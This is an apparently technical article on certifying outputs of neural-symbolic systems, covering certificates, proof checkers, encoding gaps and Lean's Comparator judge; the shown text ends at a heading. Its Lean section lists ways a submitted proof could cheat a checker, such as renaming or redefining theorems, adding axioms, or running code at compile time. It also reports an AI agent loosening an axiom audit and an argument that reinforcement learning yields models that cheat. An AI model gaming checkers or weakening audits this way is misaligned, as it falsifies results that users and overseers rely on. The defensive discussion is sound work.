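# Certified outputs from neural-symbolic systems: certificates, independent checkers and what a passed check leaves open

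## What a certificate is, and what a checker can establish

A neural-symbolic system joins a neural network to a symbolic program. The network, today usually a large language model, reads a question in ordinary language, a picture or a document and proposes something formal, such as an equation, a set of rules or a candidate answer. The symbolic program, which may be a logic solver, a rule engine or a proof assistant, applies fixed rules to exact expressions. It either derives an answer from the network's proposal or checks the answer the network gave. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes one widespread arrangement, in which a language model translates the problem into formal logic and a solver carries out the deduction. One such solver is Z3, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

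The appeal of checking outputs is that nobody has to trust the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for mandatory symbolic checks, calls this "asymmetric trust". Its algorithm returns an answer only if a symbolic verifier has accepted the model's proposal or a sound and complete solver has derived the answer itself. In the paper's test on Sudoku puzzles unlike the network's training data, the network alone failed on 10.5% at its highest compute setting. With the solver as a fallback, the system solved them all.

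Some systems also deliver a certificate with the answer, which is data that lets a separate program, the checker, verify a formal claim about that answer. The idea is older than language models. In 1991 LEDA, a library of data structures and graph algorithms, gained a program that tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later, according to *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a researcher sent the library's makers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They took some days to find the bug. The algorithm was well known and correct, but the code contained a mistake, and users had believed the program's unexplained "no" partly because of the algorithm's reputation. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify each answer in a form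 that its user can easily check.

### The triple (x, y, w)

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm returns y together with a witness w (another word for the certificate), and a checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, write φ(x) for the condition that a legal input meets, ψ(x, y) for the statement that y is correct for x, and W(x, y, w) for the test that the checker carries out. The scheme works if one can prove

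φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) ⟹ ψ(x, y).

Both papers illustrate this with the greatest common divisor. For 252 and 198, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly (252 = 1·198 + 54, then 198 = 3·54 + 36, then 54 = 1·36 + 18, then 36 = 2·18), and the last nonzero remainder, 18, is the answer. The extended version also writes each remainder as a sum of multiples of the two starting numbers, ending with 18 = 4·252 − 5·198. So x is the pair (252, 198), y is 18 and w is the pair (4, −5).

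The checker tests that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. This is enough to show that 18 is the greatest common divisor. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 and 5·198, and therefore their difference, 18. So no common divisor can be larger than 18, and 18 is itself a common divisor. Both the divisibility test and the equation are necessary, because 6 divides both numbers but is not their greatest common divisor, and 36 equals 8·252 − 10·198 but does not divide 198.

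The argument holds whether 4 and −5 came from Euclid's algorithm, a language model or a lucky guess. The pair −7 and 9 would also work.

### What makes a certificate good

A useful certificate is short, quick to check, and checkable by a program simple enough to trust or verify. McConnell and colleagues set two requirements, which they admit they cannot define with full mathematical rigour. It must be trivial to decide whether W(x, y, w) holds, and there must be an easy proof that W(x, y, w) makes y correct. A design can meet one requirement and fail the other. If the certificate w is the complete log of the computation, a checker can easily replay it, but showing that y is therefore correct means proving the whole program correct. If w is empty and the checker decides directly whether y is right, there is nothing to prove, but the checker has to solve the original problem again.

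The saving is slight for two three-digit numbers, but it grows with the difficulty of the task. LEDA's module for maximum matching (choosing as many edges of a graph as possible so that no two share an endpoint) has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The planarity module has 900 lines, and its checker has 130.

Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, apply the idea to answers from a language model. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a short program that tried the possible divisors and replied "yes", so a sceptic still had to trust the code or the model. When pressed further, it produced a Pratt certificate, which consists of the factorisation N−1 = 2·3·5·251³ and a witness a = 46,305,020. The checker confirms that a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that a^((N−1)/p) does not for p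 = 2, 3, 5 and 251. Such an a exists only if N is prime. Finding the factorisation can take a lot of computation, but confirming the certificate takes only a handful of modular powers.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if everything it accepts follows from the formal problem. It is complete if every correct answer has some certificate that the checker would accept. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck treat soundness as the one essential property and completeness as desirable, and they note that a checker that rejects everything is sound. The gcd checker is sound, and it is also complete because suitable coefficients always exist.

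An acceptance therefore carries more information than a rejection. If the gcd checker is given the right answer, 18, with the wrong witness (4, −4), it rejects, since 4·252 − 4·198 is 216. The user learns that there is an error in the answer or the certificate, but not which. The essay *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* emphasizes that a rejected certificate leaves the user with no answer, much as if the program had crashed, and that having no answer is already a failure for software flying an aircraft through bad weather. Sudoku has a complete solver to fall back on. When a task has none, the system must try again or abstain, that is, return no certified answer.

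Soundness is a property of the program that runs, and even a short program can be unsound. Mehlhorn used to say that LEDA's checkers are so simple that one may assume they are correct. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove the matching checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belong to the graph. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) prints the code, which reads only the length of the proposed matching. Any list of the right length would pass if the rest of the certificate was in order.

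The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to be reliable: the checker, the inputs it receives, the compiler and the operating system. Proof assistants shrink their own part of it by having a small kernel check every proof. A formal proof about a checker removes one item from the trusted base but can leave others. For example, Abdulaziz and colleagues note that the verification covered a manual translation of the matching checker into other languages, while LEDA's own program is in C++.

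Independence matters most for checkers that nobody has proved sound. A checker is independent of the producer to the extent that it has different code, different authors and a different method. Separate code keeps a bug in the producer out of the checker. A different method also helps. The gcd checker multiplies and divides, whereas a second run of Euclid's algorithm might repeat an error from the first. Separate authorship guards against a shared misunderstanding of the task. The LEDA team's explanation of its flaw, that they had apparently taken the edge test for granted, suggests this danger is real. Namjoshi and Zuck add that a certificate depends only on the specification, so users can run several checkers on the same certificate, such as different solvers, and gain confidence if all accept it.

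Bowers and Ludäscher's other case study shows what can happen without any of this. Their AI system read 164 pages of briefs from a United States Supreme Court case and built a graph of 40 arguments joined by 92 relations of attack and support. At the user's request, the same system then wrote the program to verify the graph. The program confirms that every relation joins two arguments in the file. It also prints a message that it has verified the arguments' chronological order, but the published loop for this test compares nothing, so the message appears whatever the order. The system did warn that assessing legal accuracy requires an expert.

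### A misread digit

Suppose now that the checker is sound, and that a language model translates the user's question into input for the symbolic program. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, which is 18, but the model writes 189 instead of 198. The symbolic program returns 63 with the witness 63 = 1·252 − 1·189. The checker confirms that 63 divides 252 (four times) and 189 (three times), and that the difference is 63, so it accepts 63 even though the user's question has a different answer.

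McConnell and colleagues considered a related problem, in which a faulty program alters its input, and advised that the checker work from a private copy. A checker given the pair (252, 198) would have rejected 63, which does not divide 198. But they assumed that the user supplies the input x, whereas here the model writes x and the only earlier version is a sentence in English.

The checker cannot detect a misread request because it is a function of only the formal input, the output and the certificate, not the question the user intended. Suppose a second user wants the greatest common divisor of 252 and 189, and the model reads that request correctly. Both users' requests lead to the triple ((252, 189), 63, (1, −1)), so the checker accepts both, even though 63 is the right answer only for the second user. A more careful or formally verified checker would have the same limitation, since a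 function always gives the same result for the same arguments.

Comparing answers with an answer key does not always expose the error either. If the model had misread 198 as 234, the output would still have been 18, with the valid witness 18 = 252 − 234, so the answer would have matched the key even though the formal input was wrong. Singh and colleagues study this kind of error in logic problems, where an encoding can run without errors and produce the expected solver verdict, yet not be logically equivalent to a reference encoding. They prove that when each such encoding is paired with an equivalent one that has the same verdict, any score computed from the verdict alone ties on every pair and therefore performs exactly at chance.

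That result covers only scores that depend on the verdict. It does not apply to a program that also reads the source problem and the encoding, such as the model Singh and colleagues train. This kind of program estimates whether a formal text agrees with an English one. It cannot prove that they agree, because the English text has no formal definition. Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open question how to certify a task whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

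### Three links between an accepted certificate and a right answer

An answer with an accepted certificate is right when the checker is sound, the claim follows from the formal input, and the formal input means what the user asked. If the checker is sound, acceptance establishes that the claim follows from the input, but not that the input means what the user asked. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system that derives certified answers from facts and rules proposed by a model. It accordingly states its guarantees as conditional on the soundness of the system's checkers, including the one that compares each proposal with its source.

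The gcd example can break at each of these places. In every row below the user asked about 252 and 198.

| Formal input | Answer and witness | Checker | Right for the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (252, 198) | 18, (4, −5) | accepts | yes |
| (252, 198) | 18, (4, −4) | rejects | yes, but the witness is faulty |
| (252, 198) | 36, (8, −10) | rejects; an unsound checker that skips the divisions would accept | no |
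| (252, 234) | 18, (1, −1) | accepts | yes, by luck |
| (252, 189) | 63, (1, −1) | accepts | no |

Experts also make mistakes about what formal statements mean. Alkassar and colleagues state the gcd rule formally and say that all five numbers in it are nonnegative integers, including the two coefficients. The rule is true as printed, but it covers only pairs in which one number divides the other, and it excludes 4 and −5. McConnell and colleagues allow any integer coefficients.

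Errors can also arise after the check, because in many systems a language model puts the solver's verdict into words for the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines the gap between the verdict the solver verified and the answer the user receives.

### One answer or the average

A certificate concerns a single answer. McConnell and colleagues call this instance correctness, meaning that an accepted certificate tells the user that the program worked on this input, but not whether it will work on the next one. An accuracy figure describes performance across many inputs. If a gcd program without certificates is right on 90% of test inputs, a user holding one of its outputs cannot tell whether it belongs to the other 10%. With certificates and a sound checker, the same program becomes usable because every wrong output fails the check. Since a failed check leaves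 the user without an accepted answer, the certificate yield, which is the share of attempted tasks that end in an accepted certificate, needs reporting too.

The essay on decision-making systems likens a certificate to a tax return, which shows how one taxpayer's figure was calculated. An auditor can check the calculation without knowing the rest of the tax code. But the stated income has to come from somewhere, and in a neural-symbolic system the model supplies the equivalent input. The evidence for that input is usually, again, an average over many cases. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models that translated 303 reasoning problems into Lean, the language of a proof assistant, and proved them there. Their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time, but a valid proof did not guarantee that the formalisation was faithful to the original problem.

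## Solver certificates: unsatisfiability proofs and Farkas certificates for neural networks

When a set of conditions can all hold at once, a solver such as Z3 returns an example, which anyone can check by substituting the values. A negative answer comes with no such example, but neural-symbolic systems often need negative answers. To show that a conclusion follows from some premises, the system uses the solver to check whether the premises could hold while the conclusion is false, and relies on the answer "no". Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that many of the strongest results in security analysis, such as the absence of any attack path, are also negative answers that nobody can check by inspection.

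The simplest case has only true-or-false variables. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and decides whether some assignment makes every clause true. Take these four:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

Making a and b both true satisfies the first three clauses, and that assignment is the certificate. Adding the fourth clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false. A table of all the assignments would prove this, but its length doubles with every variable, reaching about 10³⁰ rows for 100 variables.

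### Reverse unit propagation

A more practical proof adds clauses one at a time, each justified by the clauses already present, until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The usual test for a new clause is reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal (a variable or its negation) in the new clause is false. It then looks for an existing clause whose literals are all false except one, sets that literal to true, and repeats. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the assumption contradicts the existing clauses, so the new clause follows from them.

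In the example, the proof first adds the one-literal clause a. The checker assumes a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. So a follows and becomes clause 5. The proof then adds the empty clause, which has no literals to assume false. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 forces b to be true, and clause 4 is then false, which completes the proof.

The proof needs clause 5 because none of the original clauses has just one literal. Without it, propagation cannot start, and the empty clause would fail the test. RUP never accepts a clause that does not follow, but it rejects some that do, so the solver has to supply enough intermediate clauses for every step to pass. Solvers can do this easily because they learn new clauses as they search and can write them to a file.

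### From DRAT to LRAT

The DRAT format (short for deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) records added and deleted clauses. It numbers the variables, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with 0. With a as 1 and b as 2, the whole proof is:

```
1 0
0
```

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced LRAT, which numbers the clauses and adds hints. The hints list the clauses that propagation will use, in order:

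```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line defines clause 5. Its only literal is 1, meaning a, and the hints after the zero are clauses 1 and 2. The second line defines clause 6, which is empty, with hints 5, 3 and 4. The checker follows the hints without searching. If the second line left out hint 5, the checker would reject the proof even though the formula is still unsatisfiable, because clause 3 alone forces nothing.

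A further line, `5 d 1 2 0`, could delete clauses 1 and 2 after clause 5 is added, which saves memory. The checker does not have to justify deletions, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A wrong deletion can only cause a later step to fail.

DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that RUP cannot justify. Suppose the whole formula is a ∨ b and the proof adds the clause a. This clause does not follow from the formula, since b alone could be true. But no clause contains ¬a, so if the formula has a solution, it has one in which a is true. The general rule is called resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT). A clause C passes if it contains a literal l such that, for every clause D containing ¬l, the clause formed from C and the rest of D passes the RUP test. Adding C then preserves satisfiability, which is enough for a proof of unsatisfiability.

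RAT steps can shorten a proof. In Cruz-Filipe and colleagues' refutations of an eight-clause formula, using them reduces the number of added clauses from five to three. The hints shrink only from 19 numbers to 18, because a RAT step needs a separate check for every clause that contains the negated literal. The rule also depends on being free to change a variable's value. If a variable stands for x > 0, other statements about x can restrict its value. Philipp therefore excludes RAT steps from his certificates for Z3, which reasons about numbers as well as truth values.

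### Who does the work

Before DRAT, researchers worked mainly on resolution proofs, which state for each new clause exactly how to build it from earlier ones. These proofs are easy to check but hard for modern solvers to produce. Entrants to the SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, showed no interest in them. According to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* page, the entrants found them too complicated to produce and thought they took too much space to store.

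DRAT's designers made proofs as easy as possible to produce, which moved the work to the checker. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that checking a single added clause may require thousands of propagation steps, and that finding the right clauses for those steps is the most computationally intensive part. LRAT stores the results of that search in the proof file, which makes the file larger. One small example takes three numbers in DRAT and twelve in LRAT.

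In 2016, solvers would have needed too much time and memory to write LRAT themselves, so Cruz-Filipe and colleagues extended DRAT-trim, an existing checker, to read a DRAT proof, find the hints and write an LRAT proof for a small trusted checker. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, since bad hints only make the last check fail. It could even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one. Some solvers have since begun to write LRAT directly. Philipp's test proofs include LRAT files from the solver CaDiCaL, alongside DRAT proofs that DRAT-trim converted.

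### Proof sizes, checking times and competition rules

Real proofs are far larger than two lines. A few runs in the 2014 competition produced proofs of over 100 GB, which was the local storage limit. The organisers later added a binary version of DRAT. Philipp's collection of 206 LRAT proofs takes up 21 GB, and the largest proof is 4.6 GB.

According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), checking DRAT proofs takes roughly as long as solving, while checking LRAT proofs is much faster. That year the organisers allowed a solver 5,000 seconds per problem and the checking tools 45,000 seconds. If the checker ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. Some runs also crashed because checking a large proof needed too much memory.

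The SAT Competition's 2026 rules require certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers in the Main track, which is for sequential solvers. Entrants choose one of several checkers, and the competition's *Output Format* page links to documentation for pipelines with formally verified checkers. A single wrong proof disqualifies a solver, according to *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. Solvers that use techniques that cannot yet produce certificates have a separate Experimental track. In the Parallel track, where each solver has 64 virtual cores, the *Competition Tracks* page requires only a satisfying assignment when one exists, so an "unsatisfiable" answer needs no proof.

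Proofs are possible at that scale, but they reduce performance. In 2026, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered two versions of its parallel solver Mallob, one of which checked proofs during the run. KIT (2026) reports that this version performed significantly worse overall but gave extremely high confidence in its results. The two versions also used different underlying solvers, so proof checking may not account for the whole difference.

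### Verified checkers

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two LRAT checkers with machine-checked proofs of soundness, one in the proof assistant Coq and one in ACL2. For the Coq checker, they proved that if it returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable, whatever sequence of proof steps and hints it was given.

The theorem about Philipp's checker, which is written in Rust, starts earlier, at the bytes of the input file. If the checker accepts, those bytes encode an unsatisfiable formula. AI agents, mostly instances of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. Philipp relies on the proof assistant Isabelle and the program verifier Verus to check them, while a human reviews the specifications.

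A verified checker can be as fast as an unverified one. On 65 proofs of at least 10 MB, Philipp's checker matched the unverified lrat-trim when using one processor thread, and took 38% of lrat-trim's time when using eight. It was also about eight times faster than cake_lpr, another verified checker, on the 29 proofs he ran through both. But cake_lpr's guarantee covers its machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler. He took all the timings on one laptop that was also doing other work, and calls them indicative.

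Unverified checkers have had bugs as basic as the missing edge test in LEDA's matching checker. For example, lrat-check accepts a proof consisting of the empty clause with no hints. Philipp gave it such a proof for the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), which is true whenever x₂ is, and it reported the proof of unsatisfiability as verified. DRAT-trim reads numbers with a leading zero as octal, so −010 becomes −8. If a formula states that x₈ is true and x₁₀ is false, with the latter written as −010, DRAT-trim finds a contradiction about x₈ and accepts the proof of unsatisfiability.

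A verified checker can still print the wrong result if its verification does not cover the output code. Philipp found that a version of his own checker with its exit calls swapped still passed verification, although it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. He then extended the verification to cover the choice of exit, but the instructions that print the message remain in the trusted base.

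### Farkas certificates

Neural networks compute with numbers, so proofs about them need arithmetic. Clauses can become arithmetic too. VeriPB, one of the checkers that the SAT Competition accepts, reads a clause as an inequality over variables worth 0 or 1. The four clauses become

a + b ≥ 1, a + (1 − b) ≥ 1, (1 − a) + b ≥ 1, (1 − a) + (1 − b) ≥ 1.

If fractions were allowed, a = b = ½ would satisfy all four inequalities, so the contradiction appears only after splitting into cases. If a = 0, the first two give b ≥ 1 and 1 − b ≥ 1, which add to 1 ≥ 2. If a = 1, the last two give the same result. This proof is a tree with one split and an impossible sum at each end, or leaf. Proofs about neural networks have the same structure.

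The sum at a leaf is a Farkas certificate. Consider a leaf with the conditions x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. Written with all the inequalities in the same direction, they are:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 1 | 1 |
| −x ≤ −1 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum: 0 ≤ −1 | |

The certificate is the list of weights (1, 1, 1). The checker multiplies each inequality by its weight, adds the results, and confirms that the variables cancel and leave a false inequality between numbers. The weights must not be negative, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. With weights (1, 1, 0) the sum would be y ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction by itself, so the checker would reject them.

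By Farkas' lemma, such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. If A is the matrix of coefficients and b the column of right-hand sides, the system Ax ≤ b has no real solution exactly when some w ≥ 0 satisfies wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0. As with the coefficients in the gcd example, finding the weights may take a lot of computation, but the checker only multiplies and adds.

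### Marabou's proof trees

Marabou is a program that verifies properties of neural networks. Its user sets bounds on the inputs and describes a bad output, and Marabou searches for an input within the bounds that produces it. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, so the network is safe in this respect. These networks combine weighted sums, which are linear, with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return max(z, 0) for an input z. Marabou first solves the linear part alone. If the solution violates a ReLU, Marabou splits the problem into two cases that are both linear for that unit. In one, z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, and in the other, z ≥ 0 and the output is z.

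Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, work through a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Its hidden units are f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), its output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, and the bad outputs are those between 4 and 5. The proof splits on f₂. In the inactive branch f₂ is 0, and the certificate combines these facts:

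- 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0, from the network
- −f₂ ≥ 0, with weight 2
- f₁ ≥ 0, with weight 1
- y − 4 ≥ 0, with weight 1

The left sides add up to −4, but the facts require the sum to be at least 0. In the active branch, the bound f₂ ≤ 1 leads to a similar contradiction, with a sum of −2. That bound already holds before the split, so this proof did not need the split. A checker still accepts it, because a valid proof does not have to be the shortest.

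Besides confirming the arithmetic, the checker has to test that each ReLU split refers to a unit in the network and work out the bounds for both branches itself. Otherwise a proof could refute two easy cases and leave out the one that contains an input that violates the property.

### What a verified Marabou checker costs

In 2022 Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, with a checker in C++. That checker used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and had no formal proof of soundness. In 2025 Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no assignment satisfies the network equations, the bounds and the ReLU constraints together. Their proof relies on one direction of Farkas' lemma, that suitable weights rule out a solution.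 The other direction, that such weights exist whenever there is no solution, affects only completeness.

They tested the checker on queries about vehicle collision avoidance and robot navigation. Both checkers accepted every proof, but the verified one was much slower:

| Average time per query | Collision avoidance (276 queries) | Robot navigation (180 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
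| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Checking in Imandra took 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original solving and checking combined. It was roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker alone on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easier to reason about but slow to use.

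The test problems were also small. The networks had 137 and 32 ReLUs, and the evaluation excluded 17 collision queries and 33 navigation queries because their proofs were 5 MB or larger. Desmartin and colleagues switched off some shortcuts that Marabou uses to tighten bounds, since Farkas' lemma does not directly justify them. They say these shortcuts are key to handling larger problems, and proving them sound is still future work.

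### The encoding gap

All these proofs begin with clauses or inequalities that some other program wrote. If that program mistranslates the problem, the proof can be valid and the answer wrong, as with the misread digit in the gcd example. Philipp found such a case in Sundance, a solver that produces proofs. Its input language lets a user add a temporary condition and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignores the withdrawal. Philipp's script adds x = 1, withdraws it, adds x = 2 and runs the solver. Only x = 2 should remain, so the correct result is "satisfiable". Sundance instead returns "unsatisfiable", with a proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. The verified LRAT checker accepts this proof because it is correct for the clauses the checker received.

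Another gap is that the Imandra theorem is about a network that computes with real numbers, while a deployed network normally uses floating-point numbers and rounds its results. In the common 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. A network could therefore satisfy a property in exact arithmetic by a margin smaller than its accumulated rounding error, and violate it when deployed. Exact arithmetic in the checker prevents rounding errors in the proof, but not in the deployed network.

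The property itself may also be wrong. In the small example, the query covers only outputs between 4 and 5. If the user wanted every output to stay below 4, the verdict "unsatisfiable" would not be enough by itself, because it does not rule out an output of 6. The weights in this proof happen to rule out 6 as well, because they never use the upper limit of 5. Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect their checker to Vehicle, a higher-level language for stating properties, through a certified translation. That would leave less room for error between the stated property and the inequalities, but the user would still have to state the right property.

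### Verified encodings

One way to narrow the gap is to prove the translation correct as well. Philipp did this for bit-vectors, the fixed-width numbers that processors use. Bit-blasting turns an 8-bit number into eight true-or-false variables, and an addition into clauses that describe the adding circuit. Philipp proved that the resulting clauses are unsatisfiable exactly when the original bit-vector formula is. His program certified 80 of 81 test queries, and the remaining one was satisfiable.

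The same method covers some floating-point operations, including addition and multiplication with the usual rounding rule. It could in principle also help with the rounding gap for neural networks, but Philipp applied it only to queries from program verification, not to networks. The program that reads these queries is still in the trusted base. When he planted 18 errors in it, the original tests missed 15. Three of these would have made the system unsound, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After he added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18.

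When proving a whole translator correct is too hard, a program can check each of the translator's outputs instead. Verus turns Rust code and its specification into queries for Z3. For each query, Philipp's validator recomputes the last stage of the translation and compares the result with the text Z3 received. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, and his checkers also certified Z3's answers. The packages were the checkers and his own example code, so he does not claim the same coverage for Verus programs in general.

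In the fourth of six independent reviews, a reviewer wrote a symbol that the validator and the proof checker split up differently, and the system reported a false result as validated and certified. Philipp fixed the validator and kept the example as a permanent test.

The earlier stages of Verus remain unchecked, and Philipp knows of three bugs there that let a false claim about a program pass. In each case, Verus produces an unsatisfiable query, so Z3 answers correctly and both the certificate and the last stage of translation pass their checks. To protect his own system, Philipp requires every certificate to pass a checker that does not depend on Verus.

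## Lean proofs by AI systems: the Comparator protocol and the false Collatz disproof

A list of clauses can describe a circuit but not a theorem about every whole number, so AI systems often prove such theorems in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. As with LRAT proofs, the program that finds a proof can be huge and unreliable, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the proof.

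### Proof terms

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So one proof that P ∧ Q implies Q ∧ P is a function that takes a pair and swaps its parts:

```
fun (h : P ∧ Q) => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
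```

The kernel works out the type of each piece. Since h has type P ∧ Q, its first part has type P and its second part has type Q. The new pair therefore has type Q ∧ P, and the whole function has type P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, which is the statement. If the function returned the parts in their original order, its type would be P ∧ Q → P ∧ Q, and the kernel would reject it as a proof of this statement.

In Lean, the certificate is the proof term. People and AI systems mostly build this term by calling tactics, programs that construct terms for common kinds of argument. According to Lean's reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every term that a tactic produces.

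The kernel also has to compute. Before it accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, it must establish that both sides evaluate to the same number. It must also handle inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates an induction rule from each definition. If it generates a wrong rule or accepts a malformed definition, everything built on that definition becomes unreliable. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic, but that minimum is far more than the multiplication and division the gcd checker needs.

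### Three axioms

Lean also lets users declare axioms, which are statements without proofs. Classical mathematics in Lean ordinarily uses three:

| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal. |
| `Quot.sound` | If a new type merges the elements that some relation links, linked elements become equal in it. |
| `Classical.choice` | From any type that has a member, one can pick a member. |

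Lean lets a user add a fourth axiom. A single line could declare as an axiom the false statement that 91 is prime, and the kernel would then accept a one-word proof of it. The keyword `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof, similarly assumes whatever is missing. So anyone who relies on a Lean proof needs to know which axioms it uses, directly or through its lemmas.

A program can list the axioms a proof depends on, which matters when the proof is too long for anyone to read. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that formalizes a proof in quantum complexity theory. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of it. An automated audit confirmed that the library depends only on the standard axioms. During the project, one agent loosened the axiom audit, but the change was discovered within minutes.

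### A submitted proof is also a program

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, these marks are sufficient for everyday use. They are not sufficient for a file from an untrusted source, because compiling a Lean file can run code that its author wrote.

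*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, lists several ways to abuse this. A file could change the meaning of the command that declares a theorem, run code as soon as another file imports it, or alter the Lean installation on disk. Max expects AI systems to try such things because developers have a strong incentive to train models on Lean problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards any output the checker accepts. He argues that such training consistently produces models that cheat.

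Lean users had discussed a safer judge before the bugs of 2026. In a thread on Lean's chat server, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that compares a submission with a reference statement and allows only a given set of axioms. It had to be sound, but not necessarily complete. If it accepted an invalid proof, he wanted people to react as they would to a kernel bug.

### How Comparator judges a proof

Lean's *Comparator* is a judge of this kind. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, built it for the AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions, where language models write Lean proofs. A trusted person writes a Challenge file, which contains the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The untrusted party supplies a Solution file, which contains the same statement and a proof.

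Suppose the challenge is to prove that 91 is prime. Since 91 = 7 × 13, any accepted solution must be a cheat. The simplest cheat is to prove a different theorem, such as that 97 is prime, and give it the name the challenge asked for. Comparator requires the theorem in the Solution file to match the statement in the Challenge file.

Comparator requires every declaration that the statement uses to be the same in both files. Otherwise, the Solution could state the theorem in the same words but define "prime" so that every odd number counts. Comparator also compares the basic declarations that have a special meaning for the kernel, even if the statement does not mention them.

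The Solution could leave the statement and all its definitions unchanged but assume the result as an axiom. Comparator finds the axioms the proof depends on and rejects the submission if any is not on a permitted list. In the documented configuration, this list contains the three standard axioms, so a proof that uses `sorry` also fails.

A more sophisticated submission could attack Comparator itself. Comparator compiles the Solution inside a sandbox called landrun, where the submitted code can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build directory and the system's device directory. A separate program, lean4export, then runs in its own sandbox and writes the compiled declarations to a text file. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files because they go straight into a program's memory, where a crafted file could do damage. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs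 that extend Lean, calls the text file a "narrow, inert channel". It contains definitions and proof terms but no executable code.

Comparator then passes all the exported declarations through the kernel again. The kernel already checked them during compilation, but the submitted code was running in the same process and could have interfered. Comparator can also give the declarations to nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Any program that reads the export format can serve as another checker, much as different programs can check the same LRAT file.

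A submission that passes all these checks proves the statement in the Challenge using only permitted axioms, and the kernel has accepted its proof. The guarantee is weaker when the Challenge leaves a definition for the Solution to fill in. For example, to ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a challenge might leave a proposition blank and require a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solution could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires another verifier, possibly a human, for every challenge of this type.

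### What remains trusted

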